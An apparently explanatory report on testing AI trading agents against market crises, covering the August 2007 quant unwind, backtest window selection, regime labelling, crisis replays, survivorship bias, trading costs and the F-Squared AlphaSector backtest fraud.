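A fund that held its positions from Tuesday to Friday would have lost about 7%. One that halved its positions before Thursday's trading, as a risk limit might require, would have lost about 11%, and one that sold everything at Thursday's close would have lost 25%.

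Khandani and Lo call their explanation of the week the unwind hypothesis. A large investment firm, probably one with losses on mortgage debt, needed cash or wanted to cut risk, and sold its stock portfolio because stocks were easy to sell. Its sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Those funds then reduced their positions to limit losses, which moved prices further. By Friday the selling had largely ended and prices rebounded.

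Several details fit this account. The early losses came while the S&P 500 was rising, which suggests the seller was unwinding a market-neutral portfolio. Losses were also largest among medium-sized companies, where this kind of strategy is most practical. The quick rebound suggests the selling pressure was temporary. But the evidence is indirect, and Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative.

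Their follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008), used individual trades to study the timing and found signs of a brief unwind on August 1 and a longer one on the morning of August 6, a day before the large losses began. A simulated market-making strategy lost money that week, which suggests that market makers withdrew capital starting on August 8. The follow-up also cites the economist Markus Brunnermeier's argument that the mortgage losses behind the wider crisis were fairly small, about what investors lose when the US stock market falls 2% or 3%, and that liquidity spirals caused much of the damage.

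A backtest that included the crisis of August 1998 would not have exposed this risk. Khandani and Lo tested the same strategy on that month, when Russia's default caused severe losses at funds that traded bonds, and found no sign of stress. They suggest that such strategies then had less money invested in them, used less leverage and had fewer links to bond trading. Trading agents could recreate the conditions behind this risk if many of them run on the same few models. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulated AI advisers and found that a measure of extreme selling by them rose from 62 to 216 basis points as their market share grew from 1% to 15%.

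### What reinforcement learning takes from calm data

A reinforcement-learning agent learns only from the rewards it receives in training. In Aldridge and colleagues' basic setup, the agent chooses an exposure of 0, 0.5 or 1, meaning that it holds cash, is half invested or is fully invested. Its reward each period is

(exposure × next return − trading cost) / recent volatility − λ × exposure × stress

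where "stress" is 1 during a market crash and 0 otherwise. The last term penalizes holding the asset in a crash, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

If the training data contain no crash, that term is always zero. Training with λ = 1 and λ = 100 would then produce the same agent, although the second setting looks far more cautious. The rest of the formula mostly rewards being invested, because prices tend to rise in calm periods.

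The definition of stress also matters. In their planned tests on US stocks, Aldridge and colleagues flag a day as stressed if the market return is below its 5th percentile. Even a calm sample has a worst 5% of days, so the rule would flag those and the agent would learn to avoid ordinary bad days.

A neural network produces an output for any input, including ones far outside its training data, but training only on calm markets does not determine what it will output in a crisis. Two agents that started from different random parameters could trade almost identically in calm markets and do opposite things when the VIX reaches 80, and a backtest on calm market data would not reveal the difference.

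Making the agent more cautious in general is a crude remedy. In the pilot by Aldridge and colleagues, a strong penalty on volatility led two of the agents to hold nothing. Training on severe conditions seems more promising. *Portfolio Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Context Rollout* (Bendatu and Lu, 2026) added generated stress scenarios to training. In the best case among 31 groups of US stocks and funds, this reduced maximum drawdown by 53% compared with other methods.

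*Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also offers some encouragement. Its agent learned to hedge options using simulated prices whose volatility changed at random, then hedged S&P 500 options on real data from 2019 to 2022. Outside 2020, its profits and losses varied about 19% less than those of a simple hedge that used only the index. The improvement was larger in 2020, when all of the simple hedge's worst 5% of results occurred.

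### Chosen in a bull market, tested in a bear market

In *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, Neagu, Khan and Kosseim (2026) tested what happens when the market changes between choosing a trading agent and using it. They trained agents with four reinforcement-learning algorithms to trade bitcoin. Each day, an agent could buy, sell short or stay out, based on price indicators and the tone of the news.

The training data ran from 2014 to 2022. For each algorithm, the team tried 180 configurations and kept the one with the highest Sharpe ratio between January 2023 and August 2024, when bitcoin gained 289%. The test ran from August 2025 to April 12, 2026, when bitcoin lost 34%.

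| Agent | Sharpe ratio, selection period | Sharpe ratio, test | Return, test | Maximum drawdown, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 2.11 | −0.55 | −23.2% | 37.4% |
| Deep deterministic policy gradient | 1.87 | 0.23 | +1.6% | 35.3% |
| Proximal policy optimization | 1.58 | −0.85 | −33.8% | 59.2% |
| Policy gradient | 1.43 | −0.33 | −14.5% | 30.0% |
| Buying and holding bitcoin | 1.95 | −0.87 | −34.3% | 49.7% |

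The agent with the best score in the rising market came third of four in the falling one. Proximal policy optimization lost about as much as bitcoin and had a deeper drawdown. In the same experiment on Tesla's stock, which rose in both periods, the two agents with the best selection scores also did best in the test.

All four bitcoin agents did at least slightly better than holding bitcoin, so they had learned something useful about falling markets. Their training data covered several crashes, including an 83% fall in 2018. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that choosing among versions of an agent by their results in a rising market can favor the wrong one, even when the agent has trained on crashes. It was a single test on one asset, without trading costs, in a much slower decline than that of March 2020.

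### Can an agent adapt in time?

Defenders of adaptive agents can reply that an agent trained in a calm market could retrain on new data, or detect the new regime and switch to a safer policy. *Adaptive Regime-Aware Stock Price Prediction Using Autoencoder-Gated Dual Node Transformers* (2026) describes a prediction system that did something similar in 2020. It has one pathway for normal data and another for unusual events, and a reinforcement-learning policy sets the threshold between them. As the crash began, the policy cut the threshold by about half and sent most stocks through the event pathway, without retraining.

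An agent retrained during a crash has very little data to learn from. Suppose daily returns in a crash have a standard deviation of 4%. After ten days, the agent can estimate that volatility to within about 22% (one standard error), which is enough to show that something has changed. But its estimate of the average daily return has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. SPY fell by about 1.8% a day on average between its peak on February 19, 2020 and its low on March 23, so ten days of returns would not reliably distinguish the crash from a volatile market with no trend. The evidence would be just about significant after 23 days, by which time the fall was over.

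An agent can therefore recognize high volatility much sooner than it can learn whether buying after falls is still profitable. This is consistent with *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026), in which the average delay in detecting a change falls quickly as the change gets larger and then levels off. For small changes, halving the size makes the delay about four times as long.

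Detecting a crisis from volatility and similar signals is more realistic. *Geometric Observables for Financial Regime Detection* (Hammond, 2026) compared dozens of detectors, including a two-regime Hamilton model, on crises between 2000 and 2024. A detector's usefulness depends on its delay. In the 2020 crash, an alarm 5 or 10 trading days after the S&P 500 peaked would have come when the index was down about 8%, early enough to avoid most of the fall. An alarm after 25 trading days would have come two days after the low.

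Even five days would have been too slow in August 2007, when the losses lasted three days, or for XIV, which collapsed in an afternoon. A high detection rate on its own therefore doesn't show that a monitor is fast enough. A monitor in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) detected a change in trading behavior in all 810 simulated trials, but an alarm at any time in the 200 periods after the change counted as a success. If each period were a trading day, the entire 2020 market crash would fit into the first 23.

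Faster detectors usually raise more false alarms. *Regime Detection in Latent Factor Models* (2026) found this trade-off when comparing simple volatility measures with more elaborate methods. In Hammond's tests, the best new detector raised 1.2 false alarms a year, compared with 3.6 for a standard machine-learning method.

To estimate roughly what those alarms cost, suppose each one keeps an agent out of the market for 20 trading days, stocks earn 8% a year more than cash, and selling and buying back costs 0.1%. A false alarm then costs about 0.7% on average, so 1.2 false alarms a year cost 0.9% a year, and 3.6 cost 2.6%. If the detector also saves the agent a 25% loss once every ten years, that is worth about 2.5% a year, and the less accurate detector's false alarms would cancel all of it.

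The more accurate detector could be useful. When Hammond used it to reduce holdings of SPY, the maximum drawdown fell by about 51% with no drop in the Sharpe ratio. But Hammond chose the detector's settings using known crises, so this approach also needs crisis data. Another of Hammond's detectors separated crises from normal periods best in the original comparison, where its average scores for the two differed by 0.83 standard deviations. On data held out for a final check, the difference shrank to about 0.26.

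After an alarm, the agent needs a policy for the crisis and a way to decide when it is over. Selling can make temporary losses permanent, as it did in August 2007 for funds that sold before Friday. The adaptive prediction system took several months to return to its normal settings after the 2020 crash, and the language-model agents in Wang's benchmark still had only 42% of their money in stocks at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

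## Checking which market conditions a backtest covers

An evaluator who receives a backtest should start with its dates. The final test usually provides the headline result, but the developer has probably used other stretches of market data along the way. The evaluator should list them all:

- Training window: the data the agent learned from. A crisis here gave the agent a chance to learn, but its results in that crisis are not a test. For a language model, this window also includes its training text, up to the training cutoff.
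- Tuning window: the data on which the developer adjusted settings such as prompts, position limits or the penalty on risk.
- Selection window: the data on which the developer compared finished versions and kept one.
- Final test window: the data on which the developer measured the chosen version. Only a crisis that falls here, and in no other window, shows how the agent handles a crisis that nobody prepared it for.

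The selection window and the test window sometimes overlap. FinMem, a language-model agent with a layered memory, has a risk-tolerance setting. Xu and colleagues point out that its developers chose the value with the highest return during the test, so they used the same window for selection and testing.

The next step is to mark which crises in the agent's market fall inside each window. The list of crises should include October 10, 2025 for a cryptocurrency agent and August 2007 for a market-neutral stock agent.

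The developer should then explain why the backtest uses these dates and disclose every other window that anyone tried. The annualized Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill, measured over six months, has a standard error of about 1.4. A developer who tested such a strategy on ten separate six-month windows and disclosed only the best would report a Sharpe ratio of about 2.2 on average. If the agent mostly holds stocks, that best window is also unlikely to contain a crisis.

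Even a small change in a backtest's dates can affect its result. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two published tests of FinMem on Microsoft's stock. FinMem gained 23% in its developers' test and lost 22% in another team's test that ended two months later, although the teams' setups may also have differed.

### How a calendar-year label can hide a crisis

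Many studies summarize market conditions with labels such as "bull" and "bear". FINSABER, the backtesting framework that Li and colleagues built, covers US stocks from 2004 to 2023, a far longer period than the developers of most language-model agents used. To compare regimes, it labels each calendar year by the return of the S&P 500:

return = (close on last trading day − close on first trading day) / close on first trading day

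A year is "bull" if the return is at least +20%, "bear" if it is −20% or lower, and "sideways" otherwise. This rule, applied to the index's closing levels, gives one bear year (2008), four bull years (2013, 2019, 2021 and 2023) and 15 sideways years. The paper's charts are consistent with this count, since all the bear-market examples come from 2008 and an example that starts in 2009 appears under sideways markets.

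| Year | Return, first to last trading day | Largest fall within the year | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | −37.6% | 48% | Bear |
| 2009 | +19.7% | 28% | Sideways |
| 2017 | +18.4% | 3% | Sideways |
| 2020 | +15.3% | 34% | Sideways |
| 2022 | −19.95% | 25% | Sideways |

The sideways group therefore includes both the crash of 2020 and 2017, one of the calmest years on record. An agent could lose a third of its money in March 2020, and the loss would barely show in an average over 15 mostly quiet years. The framework's findings about bear markets, including the poor results of language-model agents, are based on 2008 alone.

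The year 2022 missed the bear label by about two index points. The S&P 500 closed at 4,796.56 on the first trading day (Malay Mail, 2022) and at 3,839.50 on the last (MyNorthwest, *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/30/2022*, 2022). It was the index's worst year since the financial crisis (CBS News, *S&P 500 caps off dismal year with worst loss since 2008*, 2022).

The label for 2009 depends on which day the annual return starts from. Annual returns usually start from the last close of the previous year, which gives 23.5% for 2009 and would make it a bull year. FINSABER's formula starts one trading day later and leaves out a gain of about 3%, so it doesn't label 2009 a bull year.

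A reader would not learn from either label that 2009 included the last part of the crash. The S&P 500 lost 8.6% in January, its worst January up to then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bears still in charge as stock indexes tumble for the month* (2009). SPY reached its low on March 9, more than a quarter below its January high, but finished the year up almost 20%, according to ConvexTrade's *S&P 500 ETF (SPY) in 2009*.

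Li and colleagues describe the 20% threshold as standard industry convention. But investors normally apply it to a fall from a peak, and calendar-year losses that large are much rarer. From 1961 to 2025, the S&P 500 lost 20% or more in only three calendar years: 1974, 2002 and 2008. Under the rule, 1987 would count as sideways, although the index fell 20% in a single day that October.

### Other ways to label a regime

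A threshold for falls from a peak finds crashes more reliably. A 20% threshold applied to closing prices identifies three episodes between 2004 and 2023: October 2007 to March 2009, February to March 2020, and January to October 2022. It leaves out falls of 19% in 2011 and almost 20% in 2018, so the result depends on the exact threshold. It also gives the slow decline of 2022 the same label as the crash of 2020. Because a window can open halfway through a decline, the evaluator should look for the peak before the window as well as inside it.

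Selecting crises by volatility gives a different list. Requiring a VIX close above 40 would include 2008 and 2020, exclude 2022, and add brief scares in 2010, 2011 and 2015. Volatility can also be high when prices are rising. *Improving on the Markov-Switching Regression Model* (2022) tries to address this by adding a measure of trend. Three of the ten largest daily gains in the S&P 500 since 1923 came in October 2008 and March 2020. Those days belong in a crisis test, because an agent that sells short can lose heavily on them.

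The labels from statistical models such as Hamilton's depend on how many regimes the researcher allows. In *Bull and Bear Markets During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Maheu, McCurdy and Song (2020) fitted a four-state model to weekly US stock returns going back to 1885. The states were a bull market, a temporary fall within one, a bear market, and a temporary rally within one.

The model switched to a bear market by February 26, 2020, a week after the index peaked. In late November it still put the probability of a bear-market rally at 82% because volatility remained high, even though the index had passed its February peak in August. A two-state model classified the summer of 2020 as a bull market.

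These labels also change with hindsight. For July to September 2020, the four-state model's forecasts, which used only past data, gave some weight to a bull market, while its full-sample estimates clearly indicated a bear market. An evaluator can use full-sample labels to mark crises, but an agent that received them as input would be trading on information from the future.

*Anchored Identification of Market Regimes for Dynamic Asset Allocation* (2026) notes that a regime label can change just because researchers refit the model. *Downside Risk Reduction Using Regime-Switching Signals* (2024) cites evidence that hidden Markov models, the family that includes Hamilton's, are sensitive to wrong assumptions about the data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026), a three-state model's "bear" days overlapped with official US recessions by only about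 57%. Some mismatch is natural because recessions and market crises are different things, but a "bear" label from such a model doesn't guarantee that the window contains a crisis.

Recording the facts behind the labels is safer. For each window, an evaluator can list the start and end dates, the largest fall in the relevant market, the highest close of the VIX or a similar index, and the names of any crises. This takes a few minutes with public price data, and others can apply their own thresholds to the same numbers.

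### What published agents cover

Li and colleagues list the evaluation periods of nine language-model systems for investing. Two of them, TradingGPT and FinRobot, have no evaluation period. The other seven are:

| System | Evaluation period | Stocks |
|---|---|---|
| TradingAgents | 3 months | 3 |
| FinMem | 6 months | 5 |
| FinAgent | 6 months | 6 |
| FinCon | 8 months | 8 |
| TradExpert | 1 year | 30 |
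| MarketSenseAI | 1 year 3 months | 100 |
| MarketSenseAI 2.0 | 2 years | 100 |

If crises last three months, as in the earlier example, a three-month window misses every crisis 97% of the time, and even a two-year window misses them all 84% of the time.

Xu and colleagues examined the documentation of 18 papers in more detail, picking them by hand to cover the main types of design: 13 trading systems, one benchmark, two market simulators and two proposed frameworks. For each paper, they rated the reporting on each of six threats to validity as adequate, partial, absent or not applicable. They did not rerun the systems, and they warn that a hand-picked sample cannot give rates for the whole field.

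One of the six threats concerns market regimes. To count as adequate, a paper must define at least two periods with different market conditions and report results for each separately. Of the 14 papers to which this applies, the review's text lists four that qualify: CryptoTrade, FS-ReasoningAgent, HedgeAgents and InvestorBench.

The review's summary table, however, shows six because it includes FinCon and TiMi, which the review rates as partial in its text. FinCon defines only one period, of high volatility, and TiMi's four cases differ in the assets traded rather than in the period, so the right number is probably four.

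Even those four papers may not cover a crisis, because a paper could qualify by testing only a bull market and a sideways market. CryptoTrade reports separate results for rising, flat and falling markets, but all three test periods are in 2023. InvestorBench compares three market periods for only one asset.

The review also measures test length in a way that favors the papers. It uses the longest continuous test in each paper, even if that test was run on a baseline or as a robustness check. By this measure, eight of ten papers have less than a year of continuous testing, or nine of eleven if you include a paper that dates only some of its tests.

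Many published papers don't give an evaluator enough information to start the list of windows. Of the 80 studies surveyed by Xia and colleagues, only 50 reported a split that kept the training and test data in chronological order. The other 30 may have used one, since the survey counted unclear descriptions as missing.

### Why the window may be short

A developer may choose a calm window to make an agent look good, but a backtest can also be short for innocent reasons. Some assets are too new, such as Coinbase, one of the stocks in FinCon's tests. It went public in April 2021, so no backtest on its stock can include March 2020. Agents that read headlines can also be limited by news archives. FinCon considered only stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined. This rule also lets information from the test period influence the choice of stocks.

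Cost is a weaker reason to leave a crisis out of a backtest than it may seem. Li and colleagues spent $198 on model usage to run FinAgent through one set of 20 yearly windows and $32 to run FinMem through the same set, or about $10 and $1.60 per simulated year. They used GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, and their figures leave out the cost of converting text into searchable form. A larger model would cost more, but an evaluator who needs only three months of 2020 would pay for only those months.

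The developer may also want to avoid periods covered by the language model's training data, which is a good reason to start the backtest after the training cutoff. However, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the actual cutoff can differ from the one the vendor states.

A developer's explanation for choosing a test window should match the window's dates. A developer worried that the model remembers its training data would normally start the test soon after the training cutoff and continue to the latest available data. A developer with limited data would normally start where the data begin. If the window starts later or ends earlier than the explanation requires, the evaluator should ask why and run the agent on the missing dates. A plan written before the first test is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards.

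### A coverage table for FinMem

The table below applies these checks to FinMem's original stock test, using index prices and details from Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues.

| Window | Dates | Market conditions | Crisis coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's training text | Up to the training cutoff; Xu and colleagues found no disclosure of what the model might remember | Unknown | The model may have read about past crises, and possibly about the test period |
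| Agent's training | Before October 6, 2022; start date to be confirmed with the developers | Depends on the start date | Includes March 2020 only if the data go back that far |
| Choice of risk setting | October 6, 2022 to April 10, 2023 | Same as the final test | None |
| Final test | October 6, 2022 to April 10, 2023 | S&P 500 up about 10%; largest fall about 8% | None |

The test began less than a week before the S&P 500 reached its 2022 low, so almost all of that year's 25% fall had already happened. Readers could infer from a label such as "2022–2023" that the agent had traded through the decline, but it traded mainly through the recovery.

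FinMem's test did include large losses in individual stocks. Tesla fell by 53% from peak to trough during the window, and an investor who held it throughout would have lost 20%. But holding Netflix over the same six months would have returned 43%, and holding Microsoft 21%. The test therefore gives some evidence of how FinMem handles one falling stock while others rise, but very little about how it would handle a market in which nearly everything falls at once.

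An evaluator would still need the missing training dates and a separate test on a crisis. Running FinMem from February to April 2020 would cost less than a dollar in model usage, based on its cost in Li and colleagues' experiments. The evaluator would also need to check whether information about that spring in the model's training data affected the result.

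## Choosing crisis periods and replaying them realistically

A crisis replay is a backtest that uses data from a past crisis and the trading conditions of that time. An evaluator usually needs several, because an agent that copes with a slow decline may still fail in a sudden crash.

### Which crises to include

The table lists eight candidates from the past 26 years. Falls are for the S&P 500 at closing prices unless marked otherwise.

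| Type of crisis | Dates | Largest fall | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decline (technology stocks) | March 24, 2000 to October 9, 2002 | 49% | Agents that hold for months or buy after falls |
| Slow decline (rising interest rates) | January 3 to October 12, 2022 | 25% | The same, and agents that hold bonds for protection |
| Credit collapse | October 9, 2007 to March 9, 2009 | 57%, including 40% from September 12 to November 20, 2008 | Agents that borrow, sell short or own bank stocks |
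| Sudden crash and rebound | February 19 to March 23, 2020 | 34% | Agents that decide daily or weekly |
| Intraday failure | May 6, 2010 | 5% in five minutes (futures and SPY) | Agents that trade within the day or use stop-loss orders |
| Crowded unwinding | August 2 to 5, 2024 | 12% in one day (Japan's TOPIX); 4.7% in two days (S&P 500) | Agents that borrow, trade currencies or sell options |
| Policy shock | February 19 to April 8, 2025 | 19%, including 12% in the last four trading days | Agents that trade on news or sell short |
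| Sell-off in AI shares | From October 2026, still under way on December 4 | About 12% by November 5 (Nasdaq Composite) | Agents concentrated in technology stocks |

The choice of crisis periods should depend on how long the agent usually holds its positions. An agent that trades once a quarter might make no decisions during the 23 trading days of the 2020 crash, so a replay would mainly test the portfolio it happened to hold in February. Long declines test such an agent better. Between September 2001 and January 2002, for example, the S&P 500 gained 21%, then lost a third of its value by October. An agent that buys after falls would have had many chances to buy back in too early. In 2022 bonds fell along with stocks, which makes that year a good test for agents that rely on bonds to offset stock losses.

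The opposite extreme is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. Berman (2010), an adviser at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said in the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that SPY and the E-Mini, the main futures contract on the S&P 500, fell 5% in five minutes and recovered over the next ten. The index closed 3.2% lower, so a backtest on daily closing prices would treat May 6 as an ordinary bad day. Procter & Gamble was down 36% at its low, then rose more than 25% in five minutes. A stop-loss order, which sells once the price drops below a set level, could have sold the stock near the bottom.

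August 2024 was a crisis mainly for traders who had borrowed. Many had borrowed in a currency with low interest rates, such as the yen, to invest in one with higher rates, which is called a carry trade. Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024* that these trades totalled very roughly $250 billion. A rate rise in Japan and a weak US jobs report led traders to close them in a hurry. The S&P 500 had recovered the week's losses by the end of the week, but a trader forced to sell on Monday would have missed the recovery.

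The S&P 500 fell 12% in the four trading days after President Trump announced broad tariffs on April 2, 2025, then rose 9.5% on April 9 when he paused most of them. An agent that sold short after the tariff announcement could have lost most of its gains in one afternoon.

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 hit chip stocks much harder than the rest of the market. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026), while SPY's deepest fall of the year was still 8.9%, on November 11. The Nasdaq figure in the table comes from The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). This episode is useful for testing language models because it is too recent to be in most models' training data, but it can't yet be used to test how an agent handles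 a recovery.

The list should also include a crisis that hurt the agent's own type of strategy, even if the wider market was calm. For a market-neutral stock agent, that means August 2007.

### Keeping a crisis held out

A held-out crisis is one that nobody used to design, tune or select the agent. Before the first run, the evaluator should write down the list of crises, their dates, the trading costs and the conditions for passing. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) froze its plan on November 2, 2026, before development began. It also recorded a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, for every later amendment. An evaluator can do the same in a few minutes.

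Test data should come from a later period than development data. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026) shows how badly a random split can mislead. In the study, language-model agents received disguised futures data and built models to predict 20-day returns. Each agent set aside some data to check its model and reported a score, the rank correlation between predicted and actual returns. The models' true scores on later data were typically a little above 0.1.

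Of the 28 runs that set aside random days for testing, 26 gave a score more than 0.2 too high. In the 115 runs that kept the data in time order, the median error was −0.009. Random days inflate the score because two 20-day returns that start a day apart share 19 of their 20 days. If March 10, 2020 is in the training data and March 11 is in the test, the agent has already trained on most of the period that determines the correct answer.

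The remedy is to purge training examples whose outcomes overlap the test period and add an embargo, which is an extra gap between the training and test data. Suppose an agent predicts 20-day returns and uses a 200-day average as an input. Examples from the 20 trading days before a crisis have outcomes that extend into it, and the average still contains crisis prices for 200 trading days after the crisis ends. A strict evaluator would remove both stretches from the training data.

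With only a handful of crises available, setting most of them aside would leave the agent little to learn from. Leave-one-crisis-out testing uses each of them in turn:

1. Remove one crisis from the data, along with the margins on both sides.
2. Build, tune and select an agent on everything that remains.
3. Run the finished agent on the missing crisis and record the result.
4. Put that crisis back, remove the next one, and repeat.

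Using the crises of 2000–2002, 2007–2009, 2020 and 2022 produces four different agents, each with its own result, so the test measures the developer's method more than any single agent. If the method does well in three crises but loses 60% in the fourth, it could do as badly in a new one.

One drawback is that some rounds train the agent on data from after the test period. An agent tested on 2008 may have learned from 2020, when the central bank stepped in within weeks. A walk-forward test avoids this by building the agent on data up to 2006 and testing it on 2007–2009, then building it on data up to 2019 and testing it on 2020, and so on. The early rounds have few crises to learn from, but so does anyone who deploys an agent today. If the two methods give different results, the walk-forward results deserve more weight.

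Neither method can make a developer forget what happened in 2008, or remove it from a language model's training text.

A single held-out period can also mislead. In Bencsik and colleagues' validation period, 96% of the agents' valid runs scored below zero, but 98% scored above zero in all four later test years. A developer who relied on that validation period alone would have rejected nearly every model that later did well.

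The evaluator should reserve at least one crisis for the end and test the agent on it only once. If the developer sees a bad result, changes the agent and tries again, that crisis has become tuning data. Suppose a worthless agent has a 20% chance of passing by luck. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one version passes is 89%.

### AlphaSector

A backtest can include a crisis and still provide little evidence about the next one. Someone who writes a rule in 2010 already knows how 2008 went and can adjust the rule until it sells in time. The SEC's settlement order *In the Matter of F-Squared Investments, Inc* (2014) provides a real example of hindsight in a track record. The hindsight covers the decline of 2001–2002 and the early stages of the credit crisis, but not the collapse of autumn 2008, because F-Squared assembled the strategy just before it.

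The strategy, AlphaSector, invested in up to nine funds, each holding one sector of the US stock market, and moved into short-term government debt when its signals turned negative. F-Squared's co-founder Howard Present created it in September 2008, using past signals calculated by an intern at another firm. F-Squared advertised a record from April 2001, when the intern was 14, to September 2008, and told investors that it was "not backtested".

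The signals came from three different rules. Through June 2006, a sector's fund counted as rising if its 61-week average price had gone up that week. For the next two years the record used a 41-week average, and for the last three months it used the intern's own algorithm. F-Squared and Present tried several ways of turning these signals into a portfolio before Present settled on the final rules.

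F-Squared also applied each signal a week too early, so the simulated portfolio sold before the falls that had triggered the signal to sell. Between April 2001 and late August 2008, $100,000 would have grown to about $128,000 in the S&P 500 and to $138,000 in AlphaSector with the correct timing. F-Squared advertised $235,000. The timing error accounted for $97,000 of the strategy's apparent $107,000 lead over the index, and the remaining $10,000 came from rules that Present chose after the fact.

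An employee noticed the mistake in late September 2008 and told Present, but F-Squared advertised the record for five more years. By June 2014, about $28.5 billion followed AlphaSector. F-Squared admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $35 million (SEC, 2014). A court later ordered Present to pay more than $13 million (SEC, *Court Orders Former F-Squared CEO to Pay Over $13 Million*, 2018).

Applying the 41-week rule to the S&P 500 shows how much a result can depend on the crisis and the timing. The rule holds the index while the index's 41-week average is rising and holds cash otherwise. The calculation below uses weekly closes and ignores costs and interest.

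| Crisis and timing | Sells at | Buys back at | Effect of being in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009, correct timing | 1,412 | 979 | Avoids a 31% fall |
| 2008–2009, one week early | 1,478 | 940 | Avoids a 36% fall |
| 2020, correct timing | 2,711 | 2,955 | Misses a 9% gain |
| 2020, one week early | 2,972 | 2,864 | Avoids a 4% fall |

The rule works well in the long decline of 2008. In 2020, it sells when the index is 20% below its peak and buys back at a higher price. A one-week timing error would hide that failure.

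An evaluator should ask for dated proof that a strategy existed before the crisis it is said to have survived, such as account statements or the revision history of its code. It is just as important to recalculate the record from the raw signals. In 2013 the company that supplied AlphaSector's signals told Present that it couldn't reproduce the advertised performance.

### The case for leaving crises out

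A developer can defend leaving crises out of a backtest. Crises are rare, so a few weeks can decide the result of a 20-year test, and those weeks will never repeat exactly. Governments also distort prices during crises. In September 2008, stocks that the SEC had protected from short selling rose, and according to a summary by CFA Institute (2013), it is plausible that investors were anticipating government bailouts.

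Markets have also changed since then. After the flash crash, the SEC approved automatic pauses for individual stocks, so a stock might not fall in the same way today. *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* adds that prices adjust as investors adopt AI, which may erode the patterns a system learned from past data.

These reasons justify interpreting crisis results cautiously, but not omitting them. Rare months can still dominate the long-run result, as they did for Strategy A. Government intervention is a normal part of a crisis, and an agent has to trade through it. Changes in market structure affect old calm data too, so a developer who drops 2008 for that reason should also drop 2005, and should keep 2020 and 2025.

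The fairest solution is to report results with and without crises and to give the dates removed, because the choice of dates can greatly change the results. Cutting only the 23 trading days of the 2020 crash would raise SPY's return for the year from 17.2% to about 77%, because the rebound would still count. Cutting the whole period from the February peak until SPY regained that level in August would leave the return at about 17%. The version without crises should therefore leave out the recovery as well as the fall.

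### Where a replay starts and ends

A replay should start several months before the peak, so that the agent enters the crisis with a portfolio it has built itself. An agent that starts in cash on the day of the peak will look safer than it is. The agent also needs prices from before the replay begins. Wang supplies two extra years so that slow indicators such as the 200-day average work from the first day.

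The replay should also continue well past the market's low. In 2020, Wang's agents held an average of 69% of their money in stocks at the peak and 14% at the low. If the test had ended at the low on March 23, their results would have benefited from the selling without reflecting how slowly they bought back.

For an agent that decides every fifth trading day, the starting day also determines which of five possible schedules it follows. These schedules could produce quite different results in a crash as fast as the one in 2020, so the evaluator should run all five.

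### Companies that no longer exist

A replay of 2008 needs the stocks that an investor could have bought in 2008, including Lehman Brothers and Washington Mutual, which both failed that September. Using a list of today's companies leaves them out, an error known as survivorship bias. In an equal-weighted portfolio of 50 stocks, each company that goes to zero costs 2% of the account. The bias is worse for an agent that buys after large falls, because on a list of survivors no stock it buys ever goes bankrupt.

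Survivorship bias probably explains most of the lead that Wang's 56 stocks had over SPY in 2020 (40.1% against 17.2%). Equal weighting is an unlikely explanation, since the equal-weighted S&P 500 did worse than the ordinary index that year. The lead also shrinks as the test period gets closer to the date of the list, from 22.9 percentage points in 2020 to 6.2 in 2022 and −0.7 in 2026.

Such a list can make even poor decisions look good. Across Wang's runs, the stocks agents bought beat SPY by an average of 1.01% over the next 20 trading days, but the stocks they sold beat it by 0.94%.

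Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Agent Architecture*, ask whether a study fixes its list of assets with information available at the time. For a crisis replay, the evaluator could take the members of an index on the day before the replay starts and keep them all, whatever happened next. If a company fails, the data should include its prices until the last trade and then whatever its shareholders eventually received. If the agent uses a fund that didn't exist during the crisis, the evaluator can substitute the index that the fund tracks, as long as they disclose this with the results.

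### One trade at calm and crisis costs

Yao and Zheng audited 30 studies of trading with language models and found usable details of trading costs or turnover in only 14, even counting partial descriptions. Trading costs estimated in a calm market would also be too low for a crisis.

In the example below, an agent sells $1 million of a stock that trades $100 million a day. The example uses the cost formula from rta-bench-1 with invented but plausible market conditions. It also raises the fixed charge in the crisis, because bid-ask spreads widen. Costs are in basis points (bp).

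| Part of the cost | Calm market | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge | 5 bp | 25 bp |
| A tenth of the overnight price gap | 4 bp (gap of 0.4%) | 50 bp (gap of 5%) |
| Market impact: daily volatility × √1% | 15 bp (volatility of 1.5%) | 60 bp (volatility of 6%) |
| Total | 24 bp | 135 bp |
| Cost of the sale | $2,400 | $13,500 |

If the gap is downward, the agent also loses about $50,000 overnight, before its order reaches the market. A backtest that fills orders at the previous close would miss that loss.

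Trading costs in a crisis add up quickly for an active agent. An agent that replaces a fifth of its portfolio every week trades 40% of the account's value weekly, counting both sales and purchases. Over 13 weeks, it would pay about 7% of the account in trading costs at crisis rates, compared with 1.2% at calm-market rates.

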